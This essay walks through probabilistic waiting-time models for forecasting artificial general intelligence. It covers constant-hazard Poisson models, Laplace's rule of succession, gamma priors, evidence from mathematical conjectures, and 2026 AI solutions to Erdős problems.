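# Modelling the wait for undiscovered AI ideas as a random process

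## Treating an undiscovered idea as a waiting time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do all the mental work people do. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. Most forecasts of when someone will succeed draw on surveys of researchers, prediction markets or projections of computing power. A smaller group of forecasters treats AGI as something researchers might discover in any year, perhaps because it needs an idea nobody has had yet, and uses probability theory to estimate how long the wait may be.

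A waiting-time model is useful for undiscovered ideas because ordinary technology forecasting needs a measurable distance to the goal. An engineer can estimate when a chip will hold a given number of transistors by counting the transistors on current chips and extending the growth trend. Other goals can't be measured this way but have visible forerunners. A large settlement on Mars, for example, would follow years of preparation that nobody could miss. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives both as cases where a waiting-time model adds little. An undiscovered idea has neither a measurable distance nor such visible forerunners. Anyone who could describe it well enough to measure the distance left would be most of the way to having it. A forecaster can still observe how much work people have put in and that the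 work has not yet succeeded.

The wait ends with AGI, which Davidson defines as a computer program, or several programs together, able to match any human at virtually every cognitive task without costing more than the human would. A collection of narrow systems counts if together they can do all of these tasks. A program that matched people but cost a hundred times their wages would not qualify, so the missing idea could arrive years before AGI does.

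Forecast dates depend on how the goal is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the milestones, since full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. But the review also reports that different framings of the same milestone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Davidson concedes that a small change in the definition would barely affect the results of his own method, because its inputs rest on rough judgements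 about how hard the goal is.

### Waiting time, survival and hazard

Let $T$ be the waiting time: the unknown number of years, or the unknown amount of research input, between a chosen starting point and the event. The survival function gives the probability that the event has still not happened by some point $t$:

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

The term "survival" comes from the study of lifetimes, where the event is a death. For AGI, it only means that nobody has built it yet.

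The hazard is the chance that the event happens in the next unit of time or input, given that it has not happened so far. If the hazards in successive years are $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the event stays away for $n$ years only by failing to happen in each of them, so

$$S(n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

If the hazard is 2% every year, survival after ten years is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance that the idea has arrived. Adding 2% ten times would give 20%, which is slightly too high because each year's 2% applies only if the idea has not already arrived. Survival drops below one half during the thirty-fifth year.

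It is easy to mix up two probabilities that attach to the same year. At the outset, the chance that the idea arrives in year ten exactly is $0.98^9 \times 0.02$, about 1.7%. At the start of year ten, with nine failures behind, the chance is 2%. Davidson calls these the unconditional and the conditional probability. His unconditional figure for a given year is what someone should have believed in 1956, and the conditional figure is what someone should believe on reaching that year without AGI. A forecaster today wants a conditional answer. If $a$ units of effort have already failed, the chance of success by the time the total reaches $b$ is

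$$1 - \frac{S(b)}{S(a)}$$

Every model in this family consists of a choice of $S$ and a count of past and future effort.

### Chance and degree of belief

A 2% hazard can be a physical chance or a degree of belief. If it is a physical chance, like a radioactive atom's fixed probability of decaying each year, then research success is partly luck (who meets whom, which experiment goes wrong in an interesting way), and even a perfectly informed observer could give no better estimate than 2%. If it is a degree of belief, the problem has some definite difficulty, say 140 years of work at the present pace, and the 2% reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about it. Davidson describes his results as reasonable degrees of belief rather than objective chances.

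In practice the two get mixed together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the approach is a dead end or that researchers have a 4% chance of finding the idea each year. Her estimate for the first year is the average of 0% and 4%, which is 2%. Ten years then pass without success. That outcome was certain if the approach is a dead end, but had a probability of $0.96^{10}$, about 66%, if the yearly chance is 4%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, lowers her confidence in the 4% chance from 50% to about 40%, so her estimate for year eleven is about 1.6%.

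Nothing in the world has changed over those ten years. The physical chance was 4% or zero throughout, and only the belief has moved. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of Davidson's report from a research group that tracks AI trends, makes the same separation: the constant chance $p$ that a year of research succeeds is one quantity, and the forecaster's current estimate of it is another. In symbols, her survival function averages over the values $p$ might have:

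$$S(n) = E\left[(1-p)^n\right]$$

Suppose instead that luck plays no part, and the idea is certain to appear after exactly $D$ years of work, with $D$ fixed but unknown. The forecaster spreads her belief over $D$, putting 2% on the first year, 1.92% on the second, 1.84% on the third and so on, with half her belief on "never". These are the same unconditional probabilities as before. Ten years of failure rule out the first ten values, which held about 17% of her belief, and she scales up what remains. Year eleven started with 1.33%, and dividing by the surviving 83% gives 1.6% again. The formulas agree because they use only the probability that the idea appears in each year, whether that probability comes from chance or from ignorance.

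Davidson uses this equivalence to answer the complaint that research is not a series of identical, independent attempts. He points out that his formulas can be read, without the attempts, the updating or the unknown $p$, as a direct statement of belief about the total input AGI requires. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong made a harsher version of the complaint, denying that a "first trial" is clearly defined, let alone that it has a sensible probability. I think the direct reading avoids that objection, but Davidson acknowledges that without the repeated attempts, there is no reason to choose his family of curves over any other. He argues that other reasonable curves would change his answer by less than a factor of two, but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

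The distinction between ignorance and luck still matters when new information comes in, because a forecaster can reduce her ignorance by studying the problem but cannot reduce the luck. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI systems speeding up their own improvement, with ideas arriving at random and every parameter known, so luck is the only source of uncertainty. If progress consists of many small ideas, the timing stays close to a fixed value, 16.65 months in the worked example. If it consists of a few large ones, the spread is wide, with a long tail of late arrivals and a 14–20% chance of arrival within a year. These figures illustrate the paper's theorems and are not forecasts. They are still relevant to the missing idea, because a single decisive insight is the extreme case of progress in large steps. Even someone who knew the exact rate at which such insights come would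 face a wide range of possible dates.

### The isolated forecaster

Nobody can inspect an undiscovered idea, so forecasters judge its difficulty by taking an inside view or an outside view, terms Davidson takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Someone who takes the inside view maps out the steps to the goal and estimates how long each will take. For AGI, they might ask how much computation training would need, which problems remain unsolved, or how far today's best systems fall short. Someone who takes the outside view sets these details aside and asks how a set of similar undertakings, called a reference class, has gone.

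Davidson illustrates the outside view with a thought experiment. Suppose you had gone into isolation in 1956. Once a year you receive a report on the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and computation, and learn that nobody has built AGI yet. What probability should you give to AGI by some future year?

The isolated person knows that a serious scientific field set out to build AGI, that science and engineering have reached many ambitious goals over the past few centuries, and that AGI would have a massive effect on society. She can also rule out some odd patterns of belief. For instance, she should be less hopeful about the next year after 500 years of failure than after 50. But she has no news of what AI systems can do, and she cannot extrapolate their progress, compare them with the brain, poll researchers about dates or guess what fraction of the way the field has come. Davidson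 even excludes the claim that AGI won't arrive within two or three years because current systems are too far off.

He lets in some evidence from after 1956, such as a 2017 survey he cites to show that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle. He also notes a possible objection that in 1956 AI might have looked like a passing fad within computer science rather than a field on a par with physics. A person who really had stopped following AI that year might have been more pessimistic about AGI.

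A larger worry is how much evidence the approach leaves out. Davidson lists this as one of its weaknesses, noting that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important, and that leaving it out makes his near-term probabilities too high because the best systems in 2021 were nowhere near AGI. He intends the result as a starting point. Someone who arrives at 5% can then adjust it up or down for the rest of the evidence, and evidence about current capabilities can change it a lot.

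The isolated forecaster's position is less artificial than it sounds when the missing idea is one nobody has had, because everyone is isolated from that idea. The main dispute is whether AGI requires such an insight. A researcher who believes that present methods plus more computation will reach AGI has no reason to model a wait for one. Davidson's probabilities do not settle the dispute, because they cover AGI by any route, and only one of his four reference classes directly involves insight. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the work, Davidson suggests that if AGI needs a deep insight such as an algorithmic breakthrough, it may resemble a famous mathematical conjecture awaiting proof. He gives that comparison the least weight of the four because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

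### What a forecaster has to choose

All these models need a rate or a difficulty, a unit of effort, a start date and a number of required ideas. The 2% example shows how each one affects a ten-year forecast.

The rate of discovery has the most obvious effect on the forecast. At 2% a year the chance of success within ten years is 18%, at 1% it is under 10%, and at 4% it is about 34%. In the simplest models the forecaster picks one rate and keeps it, treating the arrival of ideas as a Poisson process (independent, with a constant average rate). Laplace's rule and Davidson's extension of it start from a range of possible rates and lower the estimate as failures accumulate. Forecasters who use Pareto or log-uniform distributions usually skip the rate and assign probabilities to the total effort required.

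Effort must be measured in some unit, which may be a calendar year or a fixed amount of research labour or computation. If the 2% chance applies to a fixed amount of work, and the work done each year has doubled, a decade contains twenty attempts instead of ten and the chance of discovery in that decade rises from 18% to 33%. The choice of unit alone can put forecasts decades apart, even when the forecasters agree on the difficulty.

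The start date determines how many failures a forecaster counts. If the forecaster who was torn between 4% and a dead end had started counting ten years earlier, her estimate would now be 1.6% instead of 2%. The start date makes no difference to someone certain of a constant hazard, because past failures don't change her estimate. Davidson mostly uses 1956, because he thinks the failure to build AGI before there was a field trying to build it is weak evidence about later prospects.

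The wait also depends on how many ideas AGI needs. If it needs two, each with a 2% annual hazard, and researchers can look for both at once, the chance of having both within ten years is only 3.3%. If nobody can start on the second until someone has found the first, the chance is 1.6%. Most forecasters do not know how many ideas are needed, but they can treat the number as another unknown. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) does this in an economic model of how households save when they expect transformative AI. In the model, a breakthrough can happen each month, breakthroughs differ in difficulty, and the number required is drawn at random from a bounded range. AGI may also need something other than ideas, such as a training run of a certain size, in which case the forecaster also has to estimate when developers could afford the computation.

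## Constant-hazard models: ideas arriving as a Poisson process

The simplest waiting-time model, the Poisson process, needs only one number: the average rate $\lambda$ at which ideas of the right kind arrive each year. To find the chance that none has arrived after $t$ years, cut the $t$ years into $n$ equal slices. When the slices are short, the chance of an arrival in any one of them is almost exactly $\lambda t/n$, and the idea stays away only if every slice is empty:

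$$S(t) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\left(1-\frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. Its mean is the area under the survival curve:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The half-life, the time at which survival falls to one half, is $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about $0.69/\lambda$. At a rate of one idea per century, the mean wait is 100 years and the half-life is 69. The mean is larger because a few very long waits pull it up. Two forecasters using the same model can quote different "typical" waits if one reports the mean and the other the half-life, since the mean is about 44% longer.

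The yearly hazard is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, slightly less than the rate $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the hazard is 0.995%, so the difference rarely matters. The table below starts from yearly hazards. Its last column gives the chance of seventy failed years in a row, as AI researchers have had since 1956.

| Yearly hazard | Arrival within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 75 years | Half-life | Seventy failures in a row |
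|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 31% | 138 years | 70% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 53% | 69 years | 49% |
| 3% | 26% | 53% | 90% | 23 years | 12% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 99.96% | 6.6 years | 0.06% |

While the hazard is small, the ten-year probability is nearly proportional to it. Raising the hazard from 0.5% to 1% a year nearly doubles that probability, and no other change within the model could do so because the hazard is its only parameter.

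The exponential is the only continuous waiting time with no memory. If $a$ years have already failed, the chance of surviving another $t$ is

$$\frac{S(a+t)}{S(a)} = \frac{e^{-\lambda(a+t)}}{e^{-\lambda a}} = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and $a$ has dropped out. Seventy years without AGI leave next year's chance exactly where it was in 1956. Human lifetimes are different, since an eighty-year-old has fewer years ahead than a newborn. A forecaster who held a 1% hazard in 1956 would have given 2025 as the date by which AGI was as likely as not. In 2026, with the same hazard, she would say 2095. Her date recedes by a year for every year that passes, and she has made no mistake by the model's lights.

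In the last column, someone who started with a 10% hazard has seen a run of failures that had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of happening at that rate, yet she cannot revise the hazard within the model.

### When effort grows

A year with ten thousand researchers at work should count for more than a year with fifty. The usual fix is to make the rate proportional to the number of researchers $r(t)$:

$$\lambda(t) = a\,r(t), \qquad S(t) = e^{-aR(t)}$$

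Here $a$ is the chance of success per researcher-year and $R(t)$ is the total number of researcher-years up to time $t$. The model is still memoryless if time is measured in researcher-years. The hazard per calendar year rises as the field grows, even though individual researchers get no better at finding the idea.

If the field grows at a steady rate $g$ and the yearly rate of discovery starts at $\lambda_0$, the half-life becomes

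$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g\ln 2}{\lambda_0}\right)$$

Davidson takes 4% a year as typical growth for a research field and 11% as his preferred figure for AI, based on twenty years of peer-reviewed papers, though his sources ranged from 3% to 21%. Those growth rates give the following half-lives:

| Starting rate | No growth | 4% growth | 11% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69 years | 33 years | 20 years |
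| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 84 years | 40 years |

Growth shortens the wait, and it also makes the forecast much less sensitive to how hard the problem is. With no growth, a tenfold harder problem adds 624 years. At 11% growth it adds 20. The formula explains why: for hard problems, a tenfold cut in $\lambda_0$ adds about $\ln 10/g$ years, however hard the problem was to begin with. A forecaster who is confident of continued growth can afford to be quite wrong about difficulty. The weak point is the confidence, because a field that grows 11% a year for forty years ends up more than sixty times its starting size. (Whether a researcher-year is the right unit at all is a separate choice.)

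Economists who study growth have treated invention this way since the early 1990s, when Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a model in which innovations arrive at random, at a rate that rises with the amount of labour in research. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) modelled what might determine such a rate, to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers draw production techniques from probability distributions, and a draw leads to a patent only if it beats the best technique so far. More current research makes draws more frequent, but each draw is less likely to lead to a patent as past research accumulates and the best technique improves.

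A much simpler model than Kortum's shows how the two effects can cancel. If researchers have made $K$ draws from one fixed distribution, the next draw is the best yet with probability $1/(K+1)$, because each of the $K+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best. If the number of draws per year grows at rate $g$, $K$ eventually grows at the same rate, and the expected number of new records per year settles at $g$. Sixfold growth over forty years is about 4.5% a year, so records keep arriving at about 0.045 a year, or one every 22 years, however large the field becomes. A constant hazard per calendar year can therefore reasonably describe a search that gets steadily harder while more and more people join it.

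Unlike the bar for a patent, the bar for the missing AGI idea does not move. If every draw comes from the same distribution, each has the same chance of clearing the bar, and the hazard is that chance times the number of draws, which is $\lambda(t) = a\,r(t)$ again. But *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* also allows for knowledge spillovers, where past research shifts the distribution. If earlier discoveries improve later draws, $a$ rises over time, and assuming a constant $a$ overestimates the wait.

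### How long conjectures stay open

A forecaster still needs a value for $\lambda$, but there is little data on how long ideas take, partly because most ideas have no recorded starting date. Mathematical conjectures do have one, the year somebody stated them, and the wait ends in the year somebody proves or refutes them.

Forecasters of AGI take their figures from Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the research group AI Impacts. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when each was proposed and when (if ever) it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020. Averaging over only the solved conjectures would give too short a wait, because it would leave out those still open. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes them. For each age, it finds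 the fraction of conjectures still open at that age that were then resolved, and it multiplies the surviving fractions together. This is the product formula for $S(n)$ with the hazards estimated from data. A conjecture from 1950 that was still open in 2020 counts as a survivor for seventy years and then drops out of the calculation.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. This half-life corresponds to a rate of about 0.59% a year and a mean wait of about 170 years.

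The sample consists of conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists the ways this could distort the fit. Old conjectures are perhaps more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, which would make the waits look too short. The waits could also look too long, because especially hard conjectures may be more famous. The far end of the curve is also based on very few cases. Nobody knows the net effect, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel.

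An earlier study, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), used a similar list and found a different rate. It responded to a *New Scientist* article that used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) The study used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. Its best exponential fit had a rate of 1% a year, which means a mean wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. The fit excluded waits under twenty years, because conjectures that are solved quickly seldom become famous enough to be listed.

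Hisano and Sornette were cautious about the exponential fit. Mathematicians pose about 2% more conjectures each year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, so any list contains many young conjectures that have not had time to show a long wait. As a result, the number of recorded waits falls with length at least as fast as a 2% exponential, whatever the true pattern. The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for this, but not for growth in the number of mathematicians working on the conjectures. Hisano and Sornette also tried lognormal, inverse Gaussian and Burr distributions and found no significant difference in fit. The hazard of a lognormal rises and then falls, so the data are compatible with a constant hazard but can't distinguish it from one that changes a good deal.

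Their own estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 was 41%, but the problem was still open when that year ended. The estimate looks like an unconditional probability, since a flat 1% yearly rate gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. They say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but the match suggests that they counted from 1971. For someone in 2012 who knew the problem was still open, only the next twelve years counted, and the same rate gives about 11% over that period.

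Davidson uses the 1-in-170 figure for the reference class to which he gives the least weight, although he thinks its data are better than those for the other three. That class alone gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100, counting from the start of 2021. A constant hazard of 1 in 170 would give 9% and 38%. His figures are lower because he treats 1 in 170 as the estimate for 1956 and reduces it to account for the failures since then, as in Laplace's rule.

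On the fitted curve, past failure doesn't lower a conjecture's chance of being resolved, since conjectures that had been open for a century were resolved about as often as new ones. A forecaster who takes the analogy with mathematics at face value should therefore arguably use 9% and 38%. Davidson's lower figures make more sense if the flat curve is partly an accident. Easy conjectures are resolved first, which lowers the hazard among the old ones, while the growing number of mathematicians raises the hazard for everything still open. These effects could roughly cancel in the data even if no conjecture has a constant hazard.

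### When the researchers change

Every rate in the conjectures data describes human mathematicians. AI systems began to settle open problems in 2026, so forecasters can now check how the use of AI affects the rate.

The best record concerns the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left many hundreds of open questions. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that one or two percent of the open ones were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He also warned that a problem open for fifty years may well never have been attempted. A hazard rate per calendar year is therefore a very poor measure of how hard such a problem is. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the same month that a database of AI attempts showed success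 rates of 1–2%, with the successes clustered around the easier problems.

Reported successes are poor data for estimating a hazard because people rarely announce failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the Erdős problems, picked 68 from the 652 still open, choosing those he judged most interesting and difficult. Mathematicians had given most of them a great deal of attention for decades, so Tao's warning mostly doesn't apply to them. Five AI models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

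Further attempts by Astra, with larger budgets, brought its total to five. One of these was the first problem on Bloom's list, posed in 1931. As memorylessness predicts, the 95 years it had gone unsolved were no sign that it would take much longer. The rate at which problems were solved had changed, however. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to the running tally on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

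All 68 had been open in August, so those 17 were solved within three months. At 1 in 170 a year, the expected number of solutions in that time was 0.1. Erdős problems might be easier than famous conjectures, so it is fairer to compare this rate with the past rate for Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 1,217 problems on Bloom's site, 652 of them still unsolved. Every problem Erdős posed is about thirty years old or more, so if 54% had survived that long, a constant hazard could not have been much above 2% a year. Solving a quarter of the 68 in three months corresponds to a rate of about 115% a year, more than fifty times higher, even though Bloom chose these problems partly for their difficulty.

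Repeated attempts on single problems also fit the Poisson model poorly. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. If every attempt on every problem had had the same chance of success, that chance would have been about 7%, and the probability of six successes in six attempts would have been well below one in a million. For most of these problems, the outcome depended on whether the problem was within the system's reach, and chance mattered only for borderline problems, such as the two that Astra solved once in three attempts. Spending more on the same system also produced fewer solutions than an effort-scaled rate would imply. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, compared with about twenty if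 returns had been proportional.

Solutions also came in clusters, but a Poisson process assumes that arrivals are independent. Quanta Magazine described an AI solution from earlier in 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians had solved other important problems with related techniques.

The fifty-fold speed-up in mathematics is real, but it does not give a new rate for AGI. When two groups search independently, their rates add, so a forecaster could write the hazard as a human term plus a machine term. Past conjectures can be used to estimate only the human term, because the machine term was close to zero until 2026. If the machine term grew to match a human term of 1 in 170 a year, the chance over ten years would rise from about 6% to 11%, but there are no data on how large it will be for AI research. Unlike a conjecture,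 the missing idea for AGI has no exact statement and no proof that software can check. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, when finding the right question is often the harder part. They also caution that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods, so some of these solutions may not contain a new idea.

### Ideas that depend on other ideas

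The recent Erdős results illustrate an old objection to constant hazards, which is that ideas depend on earlier ideas and tools. Nobody in 1850 could have had the insight behind modern neural networks, however many people were looking, because there were no computers to run them. On this view the hazard is close to zero until the prerequisites exist, and then jumps. If the idea still doesn't come, the hazard falls as researchers use up the obvious approaches. In the growth model that Davidson borrows from the economist Charles Jones, a single exponent determines whether past progress makes later researchers more or less productive. Davidson also accepts the objection for the distant past. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally gives almost 7,000 failures before AI research began. He instead weights those years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which gives the equivalent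 of 139 to 220 modern years.

The standard reply is that a constant rate reflects what the forecaster doesn't know, so it can be right for one person and wrong for another. Suppose the idea needs a certain tool, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, and the idea follows within weeks of the tool. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the tool exists should give the idea a 1% chance each year for as long as it hasn't appeared. Her colleague in the laboratory, who knows the tool doesn't exist yet, should give the idea almost no chance of arriving in the next few weeks, but should be almost certain of it once the tool appears.

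The reply therefore works only for changes the forecaster can't see. Anyone can see that AI systems are solving open problems, and if a forecaster keeps her old rate after seeing this, that rate no longer summarises her ignorance.

A second limit applies even to a forecaster who sees nothing. She can justify a constant rate if she knows the rate but not when the idea will come. If she is also unsure of the rate, each failure lowers her estimate of it, as it did for the forecaster torn between a 4% chance and a dead end. Had she thought annual hazards of 1% and 10% equally likely in 1956, seventy years of failure would by now have all but ruled out the 10%.

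## Laplace's rule: learning an unknown rate from years of failure

Laplace's rule of succession is for a forecaster who has no idea what the hazard is, rather than one deciding between 1% and 10%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced it with the sunrise problem. You know only that the sun has risen on every one of the $N$ days so far, and you want the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace's answer is $(N+1)/(N+2)$. After three sunrises this gives 80%, rather than the observed frequency of 100%, because three sunrises are too few to make a fourth certain.

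With AGI the event has failed to happen every time, so the forecaster wants the chance that the run will break. Suppose each year is a trial with the same chance $p$ of producing AGI, and she doesn't know $p$. Laplace gives her a uniform prior, a starting belief in which $p$ is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. The chance that the first $N$ trials all fail is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over every value $p$ might have:

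$$S(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

There is a way to see this without calculus. Drop $N+1$ points at random on a line, let the first one mark the value of $p$, and count each later point as a success if it lands to the left of the mark. All $N$ trials fail only if the first point is the leftmost, and every point has the same chance of being leftmost. The chance that the next trial succeeds after $N$ failures is then

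$$1 - \frac{S(N+1)}{S(N)} = 1 - \frac{N+1}{N+2} = \frac{1}{N+2}$$

The rule's estimate is the fraction of successes she would have if she had watched two extra trials before the real ones, one a success and one a failure. Epoch AI calls these virtual trials. They keep the estimate above zero even when no real trial has succeeded.

### Sixty-four failures

Davidson counts 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020. That makes the chance of AGI in 2021 equal to 1/66, the chance in 2022 equal to 1/67 if 2021 fails, and so on. Over the sixteen years to the end of 2036, almost everything in the product cancels:

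$$1 - \frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = 1 - \frac{65}{81} \approx 20\%$$

(The full version of Davidson's report prints one factor too many, ending in 81/82. That would cover seventeen years and give 21%.)

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been seventy failures, and the chance of success by 2036 will have dropped to 10/81, or 12%. Most of that drop comes from the shorter window. The chance over the sixteen years from the start of 2027 would be 18%, slightly less than the 20% for the sixteen years after 2020.

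After $N$ failures, Laplace's rule gives even odds of success within the next $N+1$ trials. At the end of 2020, the date by which AGI was as likely as not to arrive was 2085, and at the end of 2026 it will be 2097. Each year of failure pushes the date back by two years, because one year has passed and the forecaster also thinks the problem is a little harder. With a constant hazard, the date recedes by only one year per year.

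### Optimism at the start

At $N=0$, the rule gives implausibly high probabilities for ambitious research projects. A forecaster applying it at the end of 1956 would have put a 50% chance on AGI in the first year of work and a 91% chance on AGI within ten years, since $S(10)=1/11$. Davidson points out that the rule would give the same numbers for "building a ladder to the moon" or "touching a goat".

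The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which the forecaster has no good reason to fix at a year. If a trial is a month, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first month. The table shows the results for four trial lengths.

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | Chance of 64 years of failure | AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
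| One year | 91% | 1.5% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 0.13% | 20.0% |
| One day | 99.97% | 0.004% | 20.0% |

The last column shows that after 64 years of failure, all four versions give a hazard close to 1 in 65 a year, so the length of a trial hardly matters for forecasts made in 2020 or later. The third column is more worrying. A forecaster who held any of these priors in 1956 would have thought 64 years of failure very unlikely, which is a reason to distrust the prior.

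Davidson argues that the bad start still matters despite all the evidence since. Under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the forecaster's only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year, but she already knew that hard projects usually take a long time. If she builds that into the prior by lowering the first-trial probability (the chance she gives the first year) from 1/2 to 1/100, the 20% falls to 9%.

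Although the uniform prior treats every value of $p$ alike, it builds in a strong assumption about how fast discoveries come. If the forecaster spreads her belief evenly over the yearly chance, 90% of it goes to values above 10%, and about 0.6% goes to values at or below 1 in 170, the yearly chance that fits the record of mathematical conjectures. If she spreads it evenly over the monthly chance instead, less than 1% goes to yearly chances under 10%. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* raises the same difficulty about odds, because a prior that is uniform over a probability is not uniform over the corresponding odds or their logarithm.

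Statisticians have an alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which gives the same answer whether one works with probabilities, odds or log-odds. It puts extra weight near 0 and 1, on the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. In terms of virtual trials it amounts to half a success and half a failure, so the chance of success after $N$ failures is

$$\frac{1/2}{N+1} = \frac{1}{2N+2}$$

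The first-year chance is still 50%, and the ten-year chance is 82%, which is lower than 91% but still far too high. The result also still depends on trial length, and with monthly trials the ten-year chance rises to 95%. The prior does change the present forecast. Because the forecaster starts with only one virtual trial in total, the real failures count for more, and her chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is about 11% instead of 20%. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet the choice between them changes this forecast by about a factor of two.

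### An unknown rate in continuous time

Time doesn't come in trials, so it is cleaner to go back to the Poisson process and make its rate $\lambda$ the unknown. The convenient prior is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

Here $\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1, and the average rate is $a/b$. If the rate were known, the chance of no arrival in $t$ years would be $e^{-\lambda t}$. Since it is not known, the forecaster averages over it:

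$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t} f(\lambda)\,d\lambda = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\int_0^\infty \lambda^{a-1}e^{-(b+t)\lambda}\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^a$$

The last step works because the second integral has the same form as the one that fixes the constant in the prior, with $b+t$ in place of $b$. Bayes' rule has the same effect on her beliefs. After $t$ years of failure she again has a gamma distribution, with $a$ unchanged and $b$ increased by $t$. So $b$ behaves like a number of failed years she had already seen before the clock started, and $a$ like a number of virtual successes. Her estimate of the hazard is

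$$h(t) = \frac{a}{b+t}$$

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=50$, so that in 1956 she put the hazard at about 2% a year. After seventy failures she puts it at 1/120, or 0.8%, and gives AGI a 7.7% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Someone certain of 2% would still say 18%. The parameter $a$ controls how firmly she holds the original figure. With $a=100$ and $b=5000$ the average is again 2%, but seventy failures lower it only to 1.97%. As both parameters grow in proportion, the model approaches the constant-hazard model.

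Her estimate falls, even though every rate she considers possible is constant, because failure is stronger evidence against fast rates than against slow ones. After $t$ years Bayes' rule has multiplied her belief in each rate by $e^{-\lambda t}$, and that factor shrinks fastest when $\lambda$ is large. For example, the forecaster who thought yearly hazards of 1% and 10% equally likely in 1956 began with an average hazard of 5.5%. After ten years of failure it was 3.5%, after thirty it was 1.5%, and after seventy it is barely above 1%.

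The decline doesn't depend on the gamma curve. Differentiating $h=-S'/S$ for any prior over constant rates gives

$$h'(t) = -\operatorname{Var}(\lambda \mid \text{no arrival by } t)$$

The estimated hazard falls at a speed equal to the variance of her current beliefs about the rate. It falls quickly while she is very unsure, more slowly as she learns, and stops falling only if she becomes certain.

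A falling hazard in the data can therefore mislead. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives an example. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and several analysts who fitted curves to the results concluded that an agent's risk of failing declines as it gets further into a task. The same curves would appear if the risk were constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. Running an agent many times on the same task can separate the two explanations. A forecaster of AGI cannot do this, because the history of AI research has happened only once. She cannot tell from seventy years of failure whether her hazard is falling because researchers are using up the good approaches or only because she is learning that the idea was always hard to find.

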